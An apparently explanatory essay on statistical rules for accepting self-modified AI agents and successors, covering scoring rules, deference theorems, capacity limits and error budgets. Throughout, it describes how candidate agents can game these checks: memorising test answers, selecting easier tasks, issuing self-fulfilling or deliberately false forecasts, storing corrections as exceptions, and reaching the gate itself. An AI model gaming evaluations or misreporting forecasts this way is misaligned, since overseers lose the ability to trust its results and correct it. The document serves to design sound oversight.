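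Two strictly proper scoring rules can rank candidates differently because they penalize errors differently. If a forecaster gives an update a 90% chance of being safe and the update turns out to be unsafe, the forecaster loses 0.81 on the Brier score and 2.3 on the logarithmic score. At 99.9%, the losses are 1.0 and 6.9. The logarithmic score therefore suits designers who worry most about confident mistakes.

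Under a strictly proper scoring rule, an agent judging its own replacement must also expect its present probabilities to score better than any other particular set, so it can't foresee a gain from adopting one. Similarly, the agent in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) provably never chooses to modify itself. This seems to rule out adopting a better prediction model, because the agent can't use its current model to look ahead and recognise a more accurate one. A fair record of past forecasts and outcomes allows a comparison that doesn't depend on the agent's own opinion.

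### The luckiest of a hundred candidates

Suppose an agent generates 100 candidates, none better than the incumbent, and each would predict 70% of new cases correctly. The gate tests them all on the same 200 questions and picks the one with the highest score.

A typical candidate gets 140 questions right, but results vary by chance, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.7 × 0.3), or about 6.5 questions. The highest of 100 independent results is usually about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, which here means about 156 right answers, or 78%. The incumbent seems to have found a successor that is 8 percentage points better, but that successor will still be right only 70% of the time.

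A single candidate of this quality has less than a 1% chance of getting 156 or more right, so a reviewer who doesn't know about the other 99 candidates will find the winner's result convincing. Luck can also hide a real improvement. If one of the hundred were truly 74% accurate, it would typically get 148 right and lose to a less accurate candidate that got lucky.

The effect is larger when the candidates' errors are more independent. Candidates built on the same language model tend to fail on the same questions, so their scores differ less and the winner's advantage shrinks. If a hundred candidates give identical answers, they all get the same score and the effect disappears.

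The simplest remedy is to test the winner again on 200 new questions, where its expected score is back at 70%. Wang and colleagues' margin also helps, because ε has to cover every permitted predictor at once, including the lucky ones. For a fixed list of 100 candidates and one incumbent, a standard bound with 95% confidence puts ε at about 14 percentage points on 200 questions. A candidate must lead by at least twice ε, so it would need to score almost 99% to replace an incumbent at 70%. Reducing ε to 2 points takes about 10,400 questions. With a small test, this gate protects against luck mainly by rejecting nearly every candidate, including the one that scored 74%.

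### Leaked questions and easier questions

A larger test doesn't help if the candidate has already seen some of the answers. Suppose a candidate with a true accuracy of 70% has 40 of the test's 200 answers in its training data. It gets those 40 right and 70% of the other 160, for a total of 152, or 76%. The false gain would be just as large on a larger test if the same share of answers had leaked, and it would recur each time the test was repeated. The candidate in the earlier example whose memory file held the expected outputs of eight stored tests had this advantage.

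Unlike the outcomes of old bug reports, the outcome of a repair that nobody has attempted yet can't be in an agent's training data. Testers can have both agents forecast such outcomes now and compare the forecasts with the results later, though they must wait for those results and will usually have fewer of them.

A candidate can also score higher than the incumbent because its questions are easier. Suppose the incumbent is right about 90% of routine repairs and 50% of hard ones, and faces equal numbers of each, so it scores 70%. The candidate is slightly worse at both, with 88% and 48%, but if four out of five of its questions are routine, it scores 0.8 × 88 + 0.2 × 48 = 80%.

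True risk is the average loss over cases from a particular source, and this comparison drew the two agents' cases from different sources. Giving both agents the same questions fixes this in a test, but the problem is harder to fix in everyday use, where an agent may have some control over which tasks it takes. A candidate that passes hard bug reports to human engineers will have an excellent record on the ones it keeps, so the comparison has to include the reports it passed on.

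### Forecasts that change the outcome

Some forecasts affect the events they predict, which researchers call performative prediction. If an agent warns that a server will probably fail and engineers replace it, the warning was useful but counts as an error. Forecasts that help cause the events they predict, and so count as correct, are a worse problem for an acceptance rule.

Suppose engineers attempt a difficult repair only if the agent forecasts a reasonable chance of success, and their attempts succeed 60% of the time. The incumbent forecasts 60%, so the engineers try, and its expected Brier score is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. The candidate forecasts 5%, so the engineers don't try, the bug stays, and its score is 0.05² = 0.0025. A gate that compared the scores would accept the candidate, whose forecasts do come true more reliably, but the company would lose the 60 repairs it used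 to get from every 100 attempts.

A strictly proper scoring rule doesn't prevent this, because it ensures that honesty is the best policy only when the forecaster's report doesn't affect the chance of the event, and here it does. The assumption that all cases come from one fixed source, which Wang and colleagues also need, fails for the same reason. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026), which studies agents that rewrite the prompts, tools and code around a fixed language model, makes the assumption explicit. In its main setting, users' tasks do not depend on which agent serves them. It separately analyses tasks that drift or respond to the agent.

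Testers can keep forecasts sealed until the outcome is known, so that nobody acts on them. Both agents then predict the same events, and the pessimistic candidate correctly gets a bad score. But a sealed test can't show what will happen once people act on the forecasts, and an agent that makes its own decisions always acts on its own forecasts.

### Is better information always worth having?

If a candidate passes all these checks and does predict better, the incumbent might at least want to hear its forecasts. According to Good's theorem, a rational agent should make any free and relevant observation before it chooses. The statistician I. J. Good published a proof of the theorem in 1967.

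For example, the incumbent may have to decide whether to install an update. Installing a safe update gains 10 points, installing a faulty one loses 20, and leaving things alone is worth 0. The incumbent puts the chance that the update is safe at 60%, so installing it is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 points, and it would leave things alone. If it can first consult the candidate without losing any points, it expects an encouraging forecast half the time and a discouraging one the other half. An encouraging forecast would raise its estimate of the chance of safety to 90%, and a discouraging one would lower it to 30%. After an encouraging forecast, it would install the update, which is then worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7 points. After a discouraging one, it would leave things alone, which is worth 0. Consulting the candidate is therefore worth 0.5 × 7 = 3.5 points on average, compared with 0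 for deciding at once.

The general proof takes each possible result in turn. Given that result, the agent chooses the best option, which is at least as good as whatever it would have chosen without looking. Since this holds for every result, looking is also at least as good on average.

The theorem assumes that the agent maximizes expected utility and updates its beliefs by the standard rule of conditional probability. It also assumes that making the observation takes no money or time, forgoes no opportunities, and does not affect the events on which the choice depends. A forecast that discourages the engineers would violate the last assumption.

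Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, question the assumption that an agent can tell exactly what it has learned. They describe an unmarked clock whose single hand can point in 60 directions. Someone who glances at it when it points to 53 can tell only that it is between 52 and 54. Two of those three numbers are even, so the glance makes "even" seem more likely although the number is odd. In the same way, every even number makes "odd" seem more likely. Suppose a bet on either costs 60 cents and pays a dollar if it wins. Before looking, each bet is worth 50 cents, so a sensible person buys neither. After looking, the same person gives the wrong answer a probability of two thirds, buys that bet and loses 60 cents every time, so anyone who foresaw this would rather not look.

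Ahmed and Salow acknowledge that it is disputed whether a glance provides evidence of this kind. The exception probably matters little here, because an agent that receives the candidate's forecast as a written number knows what it received. A second exception may matter more. In *Can free evidence be bad?*, Bradley and Steele show that on plausible theories of choice the theorem doesn't extend to imprecise beliefs, such as the belief that an update's chance of being safe is between 40% and 70%.

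### From listening to handing over

Good's theorem gives the incumbent a reason to consult the candidate, but not to obey it. In the example, the incumbent hears the forecast, forms its own probability and then chooses. If the candidate takes over, its probabilities determine the choice without any adjustment by the incumbent.

Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, work out when someone should accept that arrangement, which they compare to giving an expert power of attorney. Applied to an incumbent and a candidate, their theorem states that the following conditions are equivalent:

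- **Decisions.** For any decision, the incumbent expects to do at least as well with the option that the candidate's probabilities favour as with any option it could pick itself.
- **Trust.** For any quantity and any threshold, if the incumbent learned that the candidate's estimate was at least that high, its own estimate would be at least that high too.
- **Accuracy.** The incumbent expects the candidate's estimates to be at least as accurate as its own on every strictly proper measure.

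Accuracy follows easily from the condition on decisions, because choosing which probabilities to hold is a decision whose outcome can be scored by accuracy. More surprisingly, the condition on decisions also follows from accuracy. *A global accuracy characterisation of trust* (2023) gives a simpler proof of the link between trust and accuracy.

The theorem also explains the odd consequence of strict propriety. Suppose the incumbent gives an update a 50% chance of being safe and a 50% chance of being faulty, so its expected Brier score is 0.25. By the same probabilities, a rival forecast fixed at 90% has an expected score of 0.41. But if the incumbent predicts that the candidate will forecast 90% when the update is safe and 20% when it is faulty, the candidate's expected score is 0.5 × 0.1² + 0.5 × 0.2² = 0.025. The incumbent can therefore expect to gain from a source whose forecasts track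 whether the update is safe, even though it expects no fixed number to beat its own.

The accuracy condition is demanding because it covers every strictly proper measure. Dorst and colleagues show that expecting a better Brier score is not enough, and one of their counterexamples can be applied to updates. Suppose the incumbent gives each update a 40% chance of being safe. It expects the candidate to give 90% to half of the updates, 80% of which are safe, and 40% to the other half, none of which are safe. The candidate's expected Brier score is then 0.165, which is better than the incumbent's 0.24. Suppose also that installing a safe update gains 15 points and installing a faulty one loses 85. At the candidate's 90%, installing an update has an expected value of 0.9 × 15 − 0.1 × 85 = 5 points, so the candidate's probabilities favour it. But the incumbent expects only 80% of these updates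 to be safe, which makes the value 0.8 × 15 − 0.2 × 85 = −5 points. The incumbent therefore expects to do better by installing nothing than by following the candidate's probabilities, even though it expects the candidate to have the better Brier score.

Accuracy measures differ in how heavily they penalise each kind of mistake. The candidate's overconfidence in forecasts between 80% and 90% hardly affects its Brier score, but it does serious harm in decisions that depend on whether a risk is above or below 15%. A better score on one measure therefore justifies a handover only for some decisions. Designers who know which decisions the successor will face can choose a measure that heavily penalises the errors that matter in those decisions.

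The candidate may also be better on only some subjects. According to Dorst and colleagues, the link between trust and accuracy holds for each quantity separately, so the incumbent can trust the candidate's estimates of repair times without trusting its views on security. They conjecture, but do not prove, that trusting the candidate on one question is enough to justify letting it make the decisions that depend only on that question.

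The theorem's conditions concern what the incumbent expects, not whether the test behind that expectation was sound. If the incumbent tests a hundred candidates and expects better forecasts from the one that scored highest by luck, it will satisfy the conditions and hand its decisions to a successor that is no better.

### Whose goals do the forecasts serve?

The payoffs in the deference theorem are those of the incumbent, the agent that defers. The candidate supplies the probabilities, and its recommendation is the option with the highest expected utility under those probabilities and the incumbent's utility function. The theorem doesn't cover a candidate that chooses options by its own utility function.

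Suppose the candidate correctly gives a repair an 80% chance of working. The incumbent values a working repair at 10 points, a failed one at −2, and closing the bug report without a repair at 0. Attempting the repair has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 2 = 7.6 points, so the incumbent should attempt it. But suppose the candidate cares only about closed reports, and a report stays open when the repair fails. Then closing the report immediately is worth 1 to the candidate and attempting the repair only 0.8, so it closes the report. The incumbent would not have wanted the candidate to make this decision, even though its forecast was accurate. Showing that the candidate keeps the incumbent's goals therefore requires evidence other than predictive accuracy.

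If the candidate doesn't replace the incumbent, the incumbent can keep the choice for itself and use the candidate only as an adviser, but an adviser with other aims can still mislead. If the candidate gives a forecast of 5% instead of 80%, the repair seems worth 0.05 × 10 − 0.95 × 2 = −1.4 points, and the incumbent closes the report, as the candidate wanted. Because nobody attempts the repair, no outcome shows that the 5% was false. A strictly proper rule gives a forecaster a reason to be honest only if the forecaster cares more about its score than about what others do with its forecasts.

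Greater accuracy doesn't guarantee that people can still correct the successor. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) argues that an agent that can change what it can represent, how it learns or which edits it accepts may keep performing well in the short term while later corrections become less effective. For example, a candidate successor might predict this month's repairs better than the current agent but give engineers' feedback almost no weight, so it would keep making the same mistakes after the software changes.

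## How much may a learner grow before its test results lose their meaning?

Wang and colleagues' validation rule depends on a margin of error ε, and no useful ε exists unless the agent's choice of predictors is limited. Without a limit, the agent could find a predictor that matches every answer in a test but does no better than guessing on new cases. Their paper, *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents*, first appeared in October 2025 and works out how strict the limit must be.

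### Measuring what a learner can fit

Suppose the coding agent predicts whether a proposed repair will work from a single number x, the size of the repair scaled to lie between −1 and 1. One simple family of predictors contains every rule of the form "yes if x is below k, otherwise no". For any one past repair, some rule in the family gives the right answer, whether the repair worked or failed. But if the smaller of two repairs failed and the larger one worked, no value of k fits both.

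A family of predictors shatters a set of cases if, for every way of assigning yes or no to the cases, some predictor in the family gets all the answers right. Capacity here means the VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, which is the size of the largest set the family shatters. The threshold rules have a capacity of 1.

In a richer family, the answer is "yes" wherever a polynomial w₀ + w₁x + … + w_d x^d is positive. A polynomial of degree d crosses zero at most d times. The family can match any answers on d + 1 repairs of different sizes, but it can't match answers that alternate between yes and no on d + 2 of them, because that takes d + 1 crossings. The capacity is therefore d + 1, or 11 for degree 10.

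Even if coin tosses had decided the outcomes of 11 repairs, some polynomial of degree 10 would fit all of them, but it would mispredict about half of new repairs. A perfect score on 11 repairs is therefore no evidence that such a polynomial predicts well. A perfect score on 10,000 repairs would be very strong evidence, because polynomials of degree 10 can fit only a tiny fraction of the possible combinations of outcomes for that many repairs.

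In learning theory, a family of predictors is PAC learnable ("probably approximately correct") if some learning procedure meets the following condition. For every tolerance α and every chance of failure δ, some number of training cases is enough for the procedure to find, with probability at least 1 − δ, a predictor whose true risk is within α of the lowest in the family. This is a worst-case guarantee, because the same number must be enough whatever source the cases come from. A classical theorem states that a family of yes-or-no predictors is PAC learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite.

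### Everything the agent could turn into

In classical theory, the family of functions a learner can choose from is fixed before learning starts, but an agent that modifies itself can change it. Wang and colleagues give the example of a polynomial learner that raises its degree by one whenever this increases its utility, for instance because the fit improves. Its family is modest at any moment, but if nothing limits the degree, the family it could eventually use is unlimited.

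They therefore look at the reachable family, which contains every predictor in every family the agent could reach by following its own rule for accepting changes. For a learner that is now at degree 3 and will stop at degree 10, the reachable family is all polynomials up to degree 10. It excludes programs that the agent could imagine but would never adopt.

The limit on capacity must cover all the stages together, not just each one separately. An agent could use a single fixed table of answers at each stage and be free to swap it for any other table. A family with one member can't shatter even one case, so the capacity at every stage is 0, yet the tables taken together can fit any data. An appendix to the paper states the main theorem in terms of the largest single stage, but the proof assumes, and needs, the stronger condition that all the stages belong to one family of limited capacity.

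The theorem is that worst-case learnability survives self-modification if and only if the reachable family has bounded capacity. One direction uses a standard bound. If a family has capacity K, then with a probability of at least 1 − δ, the measured error of every predictor in it on n independent cases lies within

ε = c × √( (K + ln(1/δ)) / n )

of its true risk, where c is a constant. With enough cases, ε is as small as anyone likes. A learner that picks the predictor with the fewest training errors then ends up within 2ε of the best one available to it, whatever route its changes took.

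Conversely, if the capacity is unbounded, no fixed number of training cases is always enough. Suppose the learner gets 10,000. The reachable family shatters some set of 20,000 cases. Suppose also that the source produces these cases equally often and that the right answer to each was fixed by a coin toss. Some reachable predictor is right about all 20,000, but the learner has seen at most half of them and can only guess at the rest, so its expected error rate is at least a quarter. The same argument works for any other number of training cases.

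Most of this is the classical theorem applied to a new object, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. The theorem shows only that when an agent's reachable family is unbounded, no fixed number of cases can guarantee learning from every possible source. The agent may still learn well from the source it actually faces.

### Why an agent would outgrow its data

A change can raise an agent's utility on current evidence while enlarging its reachable family beyond what its data can support. Wang and colleagues call this the utility-learning tension. Their agent accepts a change if it can prove that the change immediately raises its utility. This test is more short-sighted than the Gödel machine's, which also includes the value of waiting for a better rewrite.

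The proof that such an agent can grow without end requires strong assumptions. A change must always be available that raises the capacity by at least one and fits the current evidence perfectly. The utility function must also include a bonus for capacity, so that a richer family scores higher even when it fits no better. Few designers would write such a bonus on purpose, though a reward for adding tools or memory might have the same effect.

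Without the bonus, the polynomial learner stops sooner. A polynomial of degree 149 can fit 150 training cases with different values of x exactly, so a learner whose utility depends only on fit gains nothing from a higher degree. That is still far too much capacity for 150 cases. The stopping point also rises with every new batch of data, so over a long enough life even this learner may have no fixed limit.

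### The Two-Gate rule

The remedy is a pair of gates, and a candidate must pass both:

- **Validation gate.** As before, the candidate's measured error must be at least 2ε + τ below the incumbent's.
- **Capacity gate.** The candidate must belong to a family that the designers fixed in advance and whose capacity is at most K.

The rule counts ε twice because the test may be wrong by up to ε about each of the two predictors.

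Suppose the permitted family is the polynomials up to degree 10, so K is 11. With 10,000 validation cases and a 5% chance of failure, ε is √((11 + 3)/10,000), or about 0.037, if the constant c is 1. The measured error must then fall by about 7.5 percentage points even if τ is 0. An incumbent with a measured error of 30% gives way only to a candidate at about 22.5% or below. The price rises quickly with capacity:

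| Highest degree allowed | Capacity K | ε with 10,000 cases | Required fall (2ε) | Cases needed to keep ε at 3.7 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **10** | 11 | 3.7 points | 7.5 points | 10,000 |
| **100** | 101 | 10.2 points | 20.4 points | about 74,000 |
| **1,000** | 1,001 | 31.7 points | 63.4 points | about 717,000 |

In the last row, an incumbent that is wrong 30% of the time can never be replaced, since no candidate can improve on it by 63 points.

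Wang and colleagues let the cap rise with the training data so that the agent can keep improving, and they suggest setting it in proportion to the available data. But if K and the number of validation cases grow at the same rate, ε stays roughly constant. Smaller improvements become detectable only if the capacity grows more slowly than the data.

### Using the same test again and again

Designers usually have to replace a test after using it to choose among many candidates, because the best score may be due to luck. Under the Two-Gate rule, they can keep using the same 10,000 cases. The bound covers every predictor in the permitted family at once, so in the 95% of draws where it holds, no search through that family can find one whose score is off by more than ε. This is true however many candidates the agent tries, even if it uses earlier scores to choose later ones.

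Wang and colleagues require fresh cases or a special procedure for reusing test data if the designers adjust the family, the schedule for K or the thresholds after seeing the validation cases. A capacity gate also has to count an agent's memory file as part of the predictor, because an agent that can store the answers to any eight cases can fit those eight whatever the answers are.

Reusing the test also limits the number of accepted changes more tightly than the required improvement in true risk does. Each accepted change lowers the measured error by at least 2ε + τ, and the measured error can't go below zero. If the measured error starts at 30%, ε is 3.7 points and τ is 1 point, the agent can make at most three changes before it needs new validation cases. This strict rule suits rare, large changes, but a coding agent that improves by half a point at a time would never pass it.

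A second guarantee is that the agent's final predictor has a true risk close to the lowest in the last family the agent reached, provided that the agent picks the predictor with the fewest training errors. It doesn't follow that the final predictor is close to the best in the whole permitted family, although parts of the paper state this. Suppose the incumbent uses a straight line, and the best polynomial of degree 10 would have an error rate 6 points lower. The validation gate requires an improvement of 7.5 points, so it will almost always reject the better polynomial, and no amount of extra training data will bring the incumbent any closer to it.

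### Changes that do not enlarge the family

Some changes don't affect capacity. If the polynomial learner switches to another method of fitting its weights, it still searches the same family. So, as Wang and colleagues point out, better training methods can't restore a guarantee that was lost because capacity was unlimited.

Training can still go on too long. Many learners adjust their weights in small steps, and the paper calls the sum of all the step sizes the step mass. If the loss is smooth enough, the expected gap between a learner's true risk and its training error is at most a constant times the step mass, divided by the number of training cases. An agent that rewrites its own training schedule can keep this gap small by keeping its step mass below a fixed limit.

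An agent with a small capacity can also fail to learn if it moves to a machine with too little memory. For example, the set of rules "yes if x is above k", for whole numbers k, has a capacity of 1 and is easy to learn on an ordinary computer, but a machine with a fixed number of internal states can't store an arbitrarily large k. Some training histories that require different thresholds will therefore leave it in the same state, and it will be wrong after at least one of them.

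Real agents make several kinds of change together, so Wang and colleagues insist on one cap for the whole agent. Separate caps can together allow much more capacity than they seem to. Suppose one cap limits polynomials to degree 10, and another limits the agent to dividing the range of x into ten sections, each with its own polynomial. Each polynomial has a capacity of 11, but the combined predictor can fit any answers on 110 cases.

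### Small experiments

Wang and colleagues describe two experiments on artificial data. In the first, a learner raises the degree of a polynomial model step by step up to 30. The experiment uses 150 training, 60 validation and 1,000 test cases, and the design calls for five runs. One version follows the Two-Gate rule with a cap of 31. The others drop some of the safeguards, and the crudest accepts any increase in capacity that doesn't raise the training loss.

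The experiment's settings show how hard the rule is to apply to small samples. For 60 cases and a capacity of 31, the formula with c = 1 gives an ε of 75 points, so no candidate could pass. The experiment sets c to 0.10 instead. If ε comes from the full cap, it is then about 7.5 points, and a candidate must improve by at least 15 points. But the experimenters also flip 35% of the labels at random, so even a perfect predictor is wrong at least 35% of the time. Guessing is wrong 50% of the time, so a candidate can improve on it by only about 15 points.

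The second experiment keeps the family fixed and varies the length of training, with 500 training cases and 20 runs. One learner stops at a step mass of 2.5, and the other continues for 50,000 steps. The same three researchers report results from a comparison of this kind in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*:

| | Capped training | Uncapped training |
|---|---|---|
| **Step mass** | 2.40 | 5.76 |
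| **Accuracy on cases from the same source** | 91.7% | 91.5% |
| **Accuracy on cases from a shifted source** | 36.9% | 37.0% |
| **Test loss minus training loss** | 0.030 | 0.058 |

The gap nearly doubles while accuracy hardly changes, so a gate based only on accuracy would not detect the difference. However, the evidence is weak because the difference between the two gaps is smaller than the reported spread of either one (±0.034 and ±0.037). The comparison also does not test the boundary theorem, because neither learner's capacity grows.

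### Large networks

The bound becomes too strict to be practical for the networks inside present-day agents. Wang and colleagues mention an upper limit on the capacity of a common type of network, proportional to W × ln W, where W is the number of weights. If the constants are 1, the limit for a network with a million weights is about 14 million, and keeping ε at 3.7 points would take about 10 billion validation cases. A model with 30 billion weights would need about 500 trillion. With any realistic number of cases, ε exceeds 100 points and the bound rules nothing out. Yet large networks often predict new cases well, even when they have far more weights than training cases, apparently because training tends to find predictors that generalise.

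The paper responds that this tendency may protect a single large model but can't be relied on in an agent that repeatedly expands its capacity, because the risk accumulates. This worry is reasonable, but the paper doesn't prove it. The theorem shows that the guarantee disappears, which is already true of the first large network. It doesn't show that the hundredth expansion is more dangerous than the first, and the experiments don't involve large networks.

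The rule is more useful if designers freeze the network and count only what the agent may still change. Suppose the agent predicts whether repairs will work and may choose only among 1,000 prompts that its designers wrote before seeing the validation cases. Fitting ten cases in every possible way would take 2¹⁰ = 1,024 predictors, so the capacity is at most 9. With 10,000 cases, ε is about 3.5 points, however many weights the frozen network has. If the agent may instead write any text of 1,000 characters from an alphabet of 100, the same count allows a capacity of more than 6,600, and ε rises to about 82 points. With a few thousand test cases, this kind of guarantee can therefore cover a choice from a short list, but not free rewriting of even a one-page memory file.

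### A source that changes

The assumption that bugs come from one unchanging source doesn't fit a coding agent's work well, because the software changes, partly through the agent's own repairs. Suppose an accepted candidate is truly 1 percentage point better than the incumbent on the old kind of bug. If 1% of future bugs are a new kind that the candidate always gets wrong and the incumbent always gets right, the whole gain is lost. No number of validation cases from the old source would reveal this.

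Wang and colleagues present the fixed source as a baseline and argue that any theory of more realistic conditions must either keep the limit on the reachable family or replace it. When conditions change, a cap on capacity may well still be necessary for worst-case guarantees, but it is clearly no longer sufficient.

### Few corrections and a large learner

Engineers' corrections are also data, and there are usually few of them. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property* extends the result to these corrections. It calls an agent teachable if, after any series of permitted changes to itself, it can still take in corrections and apply them to new situations. This ability depends partly on the agent's capacity relative to the number of corrections.

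Suppose engineers send the coding agent 50 corrections a month. If its capacity is 11, it usually can't fit all 50 without changing its general rule. If its capacity is 10,000, it may be able to store them as 50 exceptions and treat every other report as before. It would then pass a test made up of the corrected cases, even though its behaviour had hardly changed.

Too little capacity is also a danger, because an agent that discards everything its present work doesn't require may lose the ability to represent a distinction that a later correction depends on. The paper therefore adds a "learnability floor" to the two gates. Testers give the candidate a fixed batch of corrections and measure how much it improves on related cases outside the batch. The gate rejects a candidate that improves too little, which only helps if the agent can't rewrite the gate.

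An advantage of the proposal is that testers can measure the response to corrections directly, even in a large network whose capacity nobody can usefully bound. So far the evidence that the response weakens is slight. After the same corrections, accuracy on related cases rose by 0.50 percentage points for the capped learner and 0.44 for the uncapped one, with spreads of 0.39 and 0.33. The paper calls the study a toy illustration and leaves open where designers of a real agent should set the floor.

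## How much evidence should each change need when changes keep coming?

An acceptance rule that is strict enough for one change may be too lax for a hundred. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, studied this problem by comparing several procedures for approving updates to software that learns to make medical predictions, such as whether a brain scan shows a blocked artery. A manufacturer can retrain such software every month, and the US regulator had proposed letting companies release updates under a procedure agreed in advance.

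### Declining by acceptable steps

The paper measures the software by its sensitivity, the share of sick patients it flags, and its specificity, the share of healthy patients it clears. An update is acceptable if it improves at least one measure and doesn't lower the other by more than a fixed margin, which is 5 percentage points in the paper's simulations. Without a margin, the rule would block an update that greatly improves one measure and slightly lowers the other.

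Suppose a program starts with a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 89%. The first update loses 2.5 points of sensitivity and gains 1.25 points of specificity. The second loses 2.5 points of specificity and gains 1.25 points of sensitivity. Each update is acceptable compared with the version before it, but together they lower both measures by 1.25 points. After twenty updates that alternate this way, sensitivity is down to 74.5% and specificity to 76.5%. Statisticians call this gradual decline "bio-creep". The term comes from drug trials, where researchers may have to show only that each new drug is not much worse than the last one.

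Feng and colleagues simulated six policies:

| Policy | When it approves an update |
|---|---|
| **Blind** | Always |
| **Fixed** | Never, so the first version stays |
| **Baseline** | If a test at the 5% level finds it acceptable compared with the first version |
| **Reset** | If a test at the 5% level finds it acceptable compared with the latest approved version |
| **BAC** (bad approval count) | If it is acceptable compared with every version approved so far, in tests that share one allowance for errors |
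| **BABR** (bad approval and benchmark ratios) | As for BAC, except that each demonstrated improvement increases the allowance |

When the proposed updates got slightly worse each time, as in the example, Reset let both measures fall well below their starting values. BAC and BABR prevented this because they also compare each update with the older, better versions.

In another simulation, the updates improved for fifteen rounds and then alternated between ten rounds of decline and ten of improvement. Baseline did about as badly as approving everything, since an update could undo most of the earlier gains and still be acceptable compared with the first version. Reset had the best average performance here because it requires less evidence for each update than BAC and BABR do. However, it does poorly when proposals get steadily worse, and a developer who sees every test result, or an agent that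 proposes its own changes, can keep finding changes that just pass, even unintentionally.

BAC allows an average of 0.2 bad approvals in any window of 15 rounds. Each test uses up part of this allowance and returns it when the test drops out of the window. Over ten windows, there could still be two bad approvals on average. A window of unlimited length would apply the limit to the whole series, but the allowance would never come back, so later updates would need ever stronger evidence. Statisticians call this "alpha-death", after the usual symbol for a test's error probability.

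BAC and BABR also assume that the patient population doesn't change. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that such procedures control errors only if all the data come independently from one unchanging source.

### One error budget for every change

Wu and colleagues proposed Statistical Gödel Machines in October 2025 and revised the paper in September 2026. Their rule replaces the Gödel machine's proof with a statistical test. A candidate must be strictly better than the incumbent on one fixed score, so there is no margin through which quality can decline. The designers also set an error budget, such as 5%, for the total probability of ever accepting a candidate that is not an improvement. Each attempt then has five steps:

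1. The agent proposes changes, tries them out on development cases and selects a candidate.
2. The gate freezes the candidate, the incumbent, the score and the method of testing.
3. The gate reserves a share of the error budget, α_k for attempt k, before it sees any results.
4. It runs both versions on fresh cases and compares them case by case.
5. It adopts the candidate if the test passes and otherwise keeps the incumbent. The share is gone either way, and the agent makes its next proposals from whichever version is now in place.

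The gate and its record of spending have to be out of the candidate's reach.

Wang and colleagues' Two-Gate rule had to keep the agent's capacity small because it tested every candidate on the same set of cases. Here the gate draws new cases after the candidate is final. Even a network with billions of weights can't have been fitted to those cases, so capacity makes no difference.

The proof that the budget works is short. Let δ be the budget, and suppose the designers have fixed the shares in advance.

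1. Whatever happened in earlier attempts, the test accepts a candidate that is not an improvement with a probability of at most α_k.
2. The probability that candidate k is not an improvement and the gate accepts it is therefore also at most α_k.
3. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities. The probability of any wrong acceptance is therefore at most α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + …, which is at most δ.

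The attempts don't have to be independent, so the agent may use everything it has learned from earlier tests to design its next candidate. With a budget of 5%, there is at least a 95% chance that every accepted change is an improvement. By contrast, if forty useless candidates each got their own independent test with a 5% error rate, the chance of accepting at least one would be 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or 87%.

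An error budget addresses Yudkowsky's worry about risks that add up over many changes, but only for risks to the average score. A change that fixes more bugs on average but adds a small chance of deleting the whole codebase may still count as an improvement. Wu and colleagues state that their result does not limit catastrophic losses.

The guarantee also depends on where the fresh cases come from. If they are drawn at random from the same stored pool every time, the guarantee holds even when the agent has already seen some of the answers, but it covers only improvement on that pool. A coding agent that had memorised the expected outputs for every stored bug report would pass and be correctly certified as better on the pool, even if it were no better at fixing new bugs.

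### The price of a later attempt

One way to divide a 5% budget over an unlimited number of attempts is

α_k = 0.05 / [k(k + 1)]

The first attempt gets 2.5%, the second 0.83% and the tenth 0.045%. The shares add up to exactly 5% because 1/[k(k + 1)] equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1), and when we add these differences, every term cancels except the first, which is 1.

A smaller share means that the candidate needs stronger evidence. Wu and colleagues give a number of pairs that is always enough for a simple test, where a pair is one case on which both versions run:

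n > (2/μ²) × ( √ln(1/α_k) + √ln(1/β) )²

Here μ is the true gain, and β is the chance of missing it. For a gain of 2 percentage points and an 80% chance of detecting it, the first attempt takes 5,000 × (1.92 + 1.27)², or about 51,000 pairs. The same calculation gives the other figures in this table:

| Attempt | Share of the budget | Pairs for a gain of 2 points | Pairs for a gain of 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
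| **1** | 2.5% | 51,000 | 3,200 |
| **10** | 0.045% | 82,000 | 5,100 |
| **100** | 0.0005% | 113,000 | 7,100 |
| **1,000** | 0.000005% | 144,000 | 9,000 |

The number of pairs needed depends much more on the size of the gain than on how many attempts came before. Testing the thousandth attempt takes less than three times as many pairs as testing the first, but detecting a gain a quarter of the size takes sixteen times as many.

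The company with the coding agent has 100 old bug reports. By this formula, it would need 3,200 new ones to certify the candidate that repaired 78 bugs instead of 70. The formula gives a cautious estimate because it doesn't account for how often the two versions give the same result. Suppose they differ on 10% of cases, with the candidate alone right on 6% and the incumbent alone right on 4%. A test that counts only the cases where they differ can detect this 2-point gain at the first attempt with roughly 2,000 pairs. That is far fewer than the formula's 51,000, but still more than most companies could collect for every small change.

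### What the rule did in simulations

Wu and colleagues first tested the rule on a program that estimates the area under a curve by dividing it into intervals. The program could use any of seven interval counts, and its score was the share of 36 test curves for which its error stayed within a tolerance. They ran 2,000 simulations of 40 rounds each. "Screening only" means accepting any candidate that does better on eight pairs.

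| Rule | Runs with a wrong acceptance | Average final score | Pairs per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Screening only** | 76.5% | 75.8% | 320 |
| **Separate 5% test for each candidate** | None | 77.7% | 2,634 |
| **Full rule with an error budget** | None | 77.7% | 2,848 |
| **Reject everything** | None | 47.2% | 0 |

The full rule accepted no wrong candidates, but it used about nine times the resources of screening and raised the final score by less than 2 points. The separate tests did just as well with slightly fewer resources. With a tighter tolerance, screening alone never accepted a wrong candidate, and all three rules that could accept changes ended with the same score, so the extra evidence didn't help.

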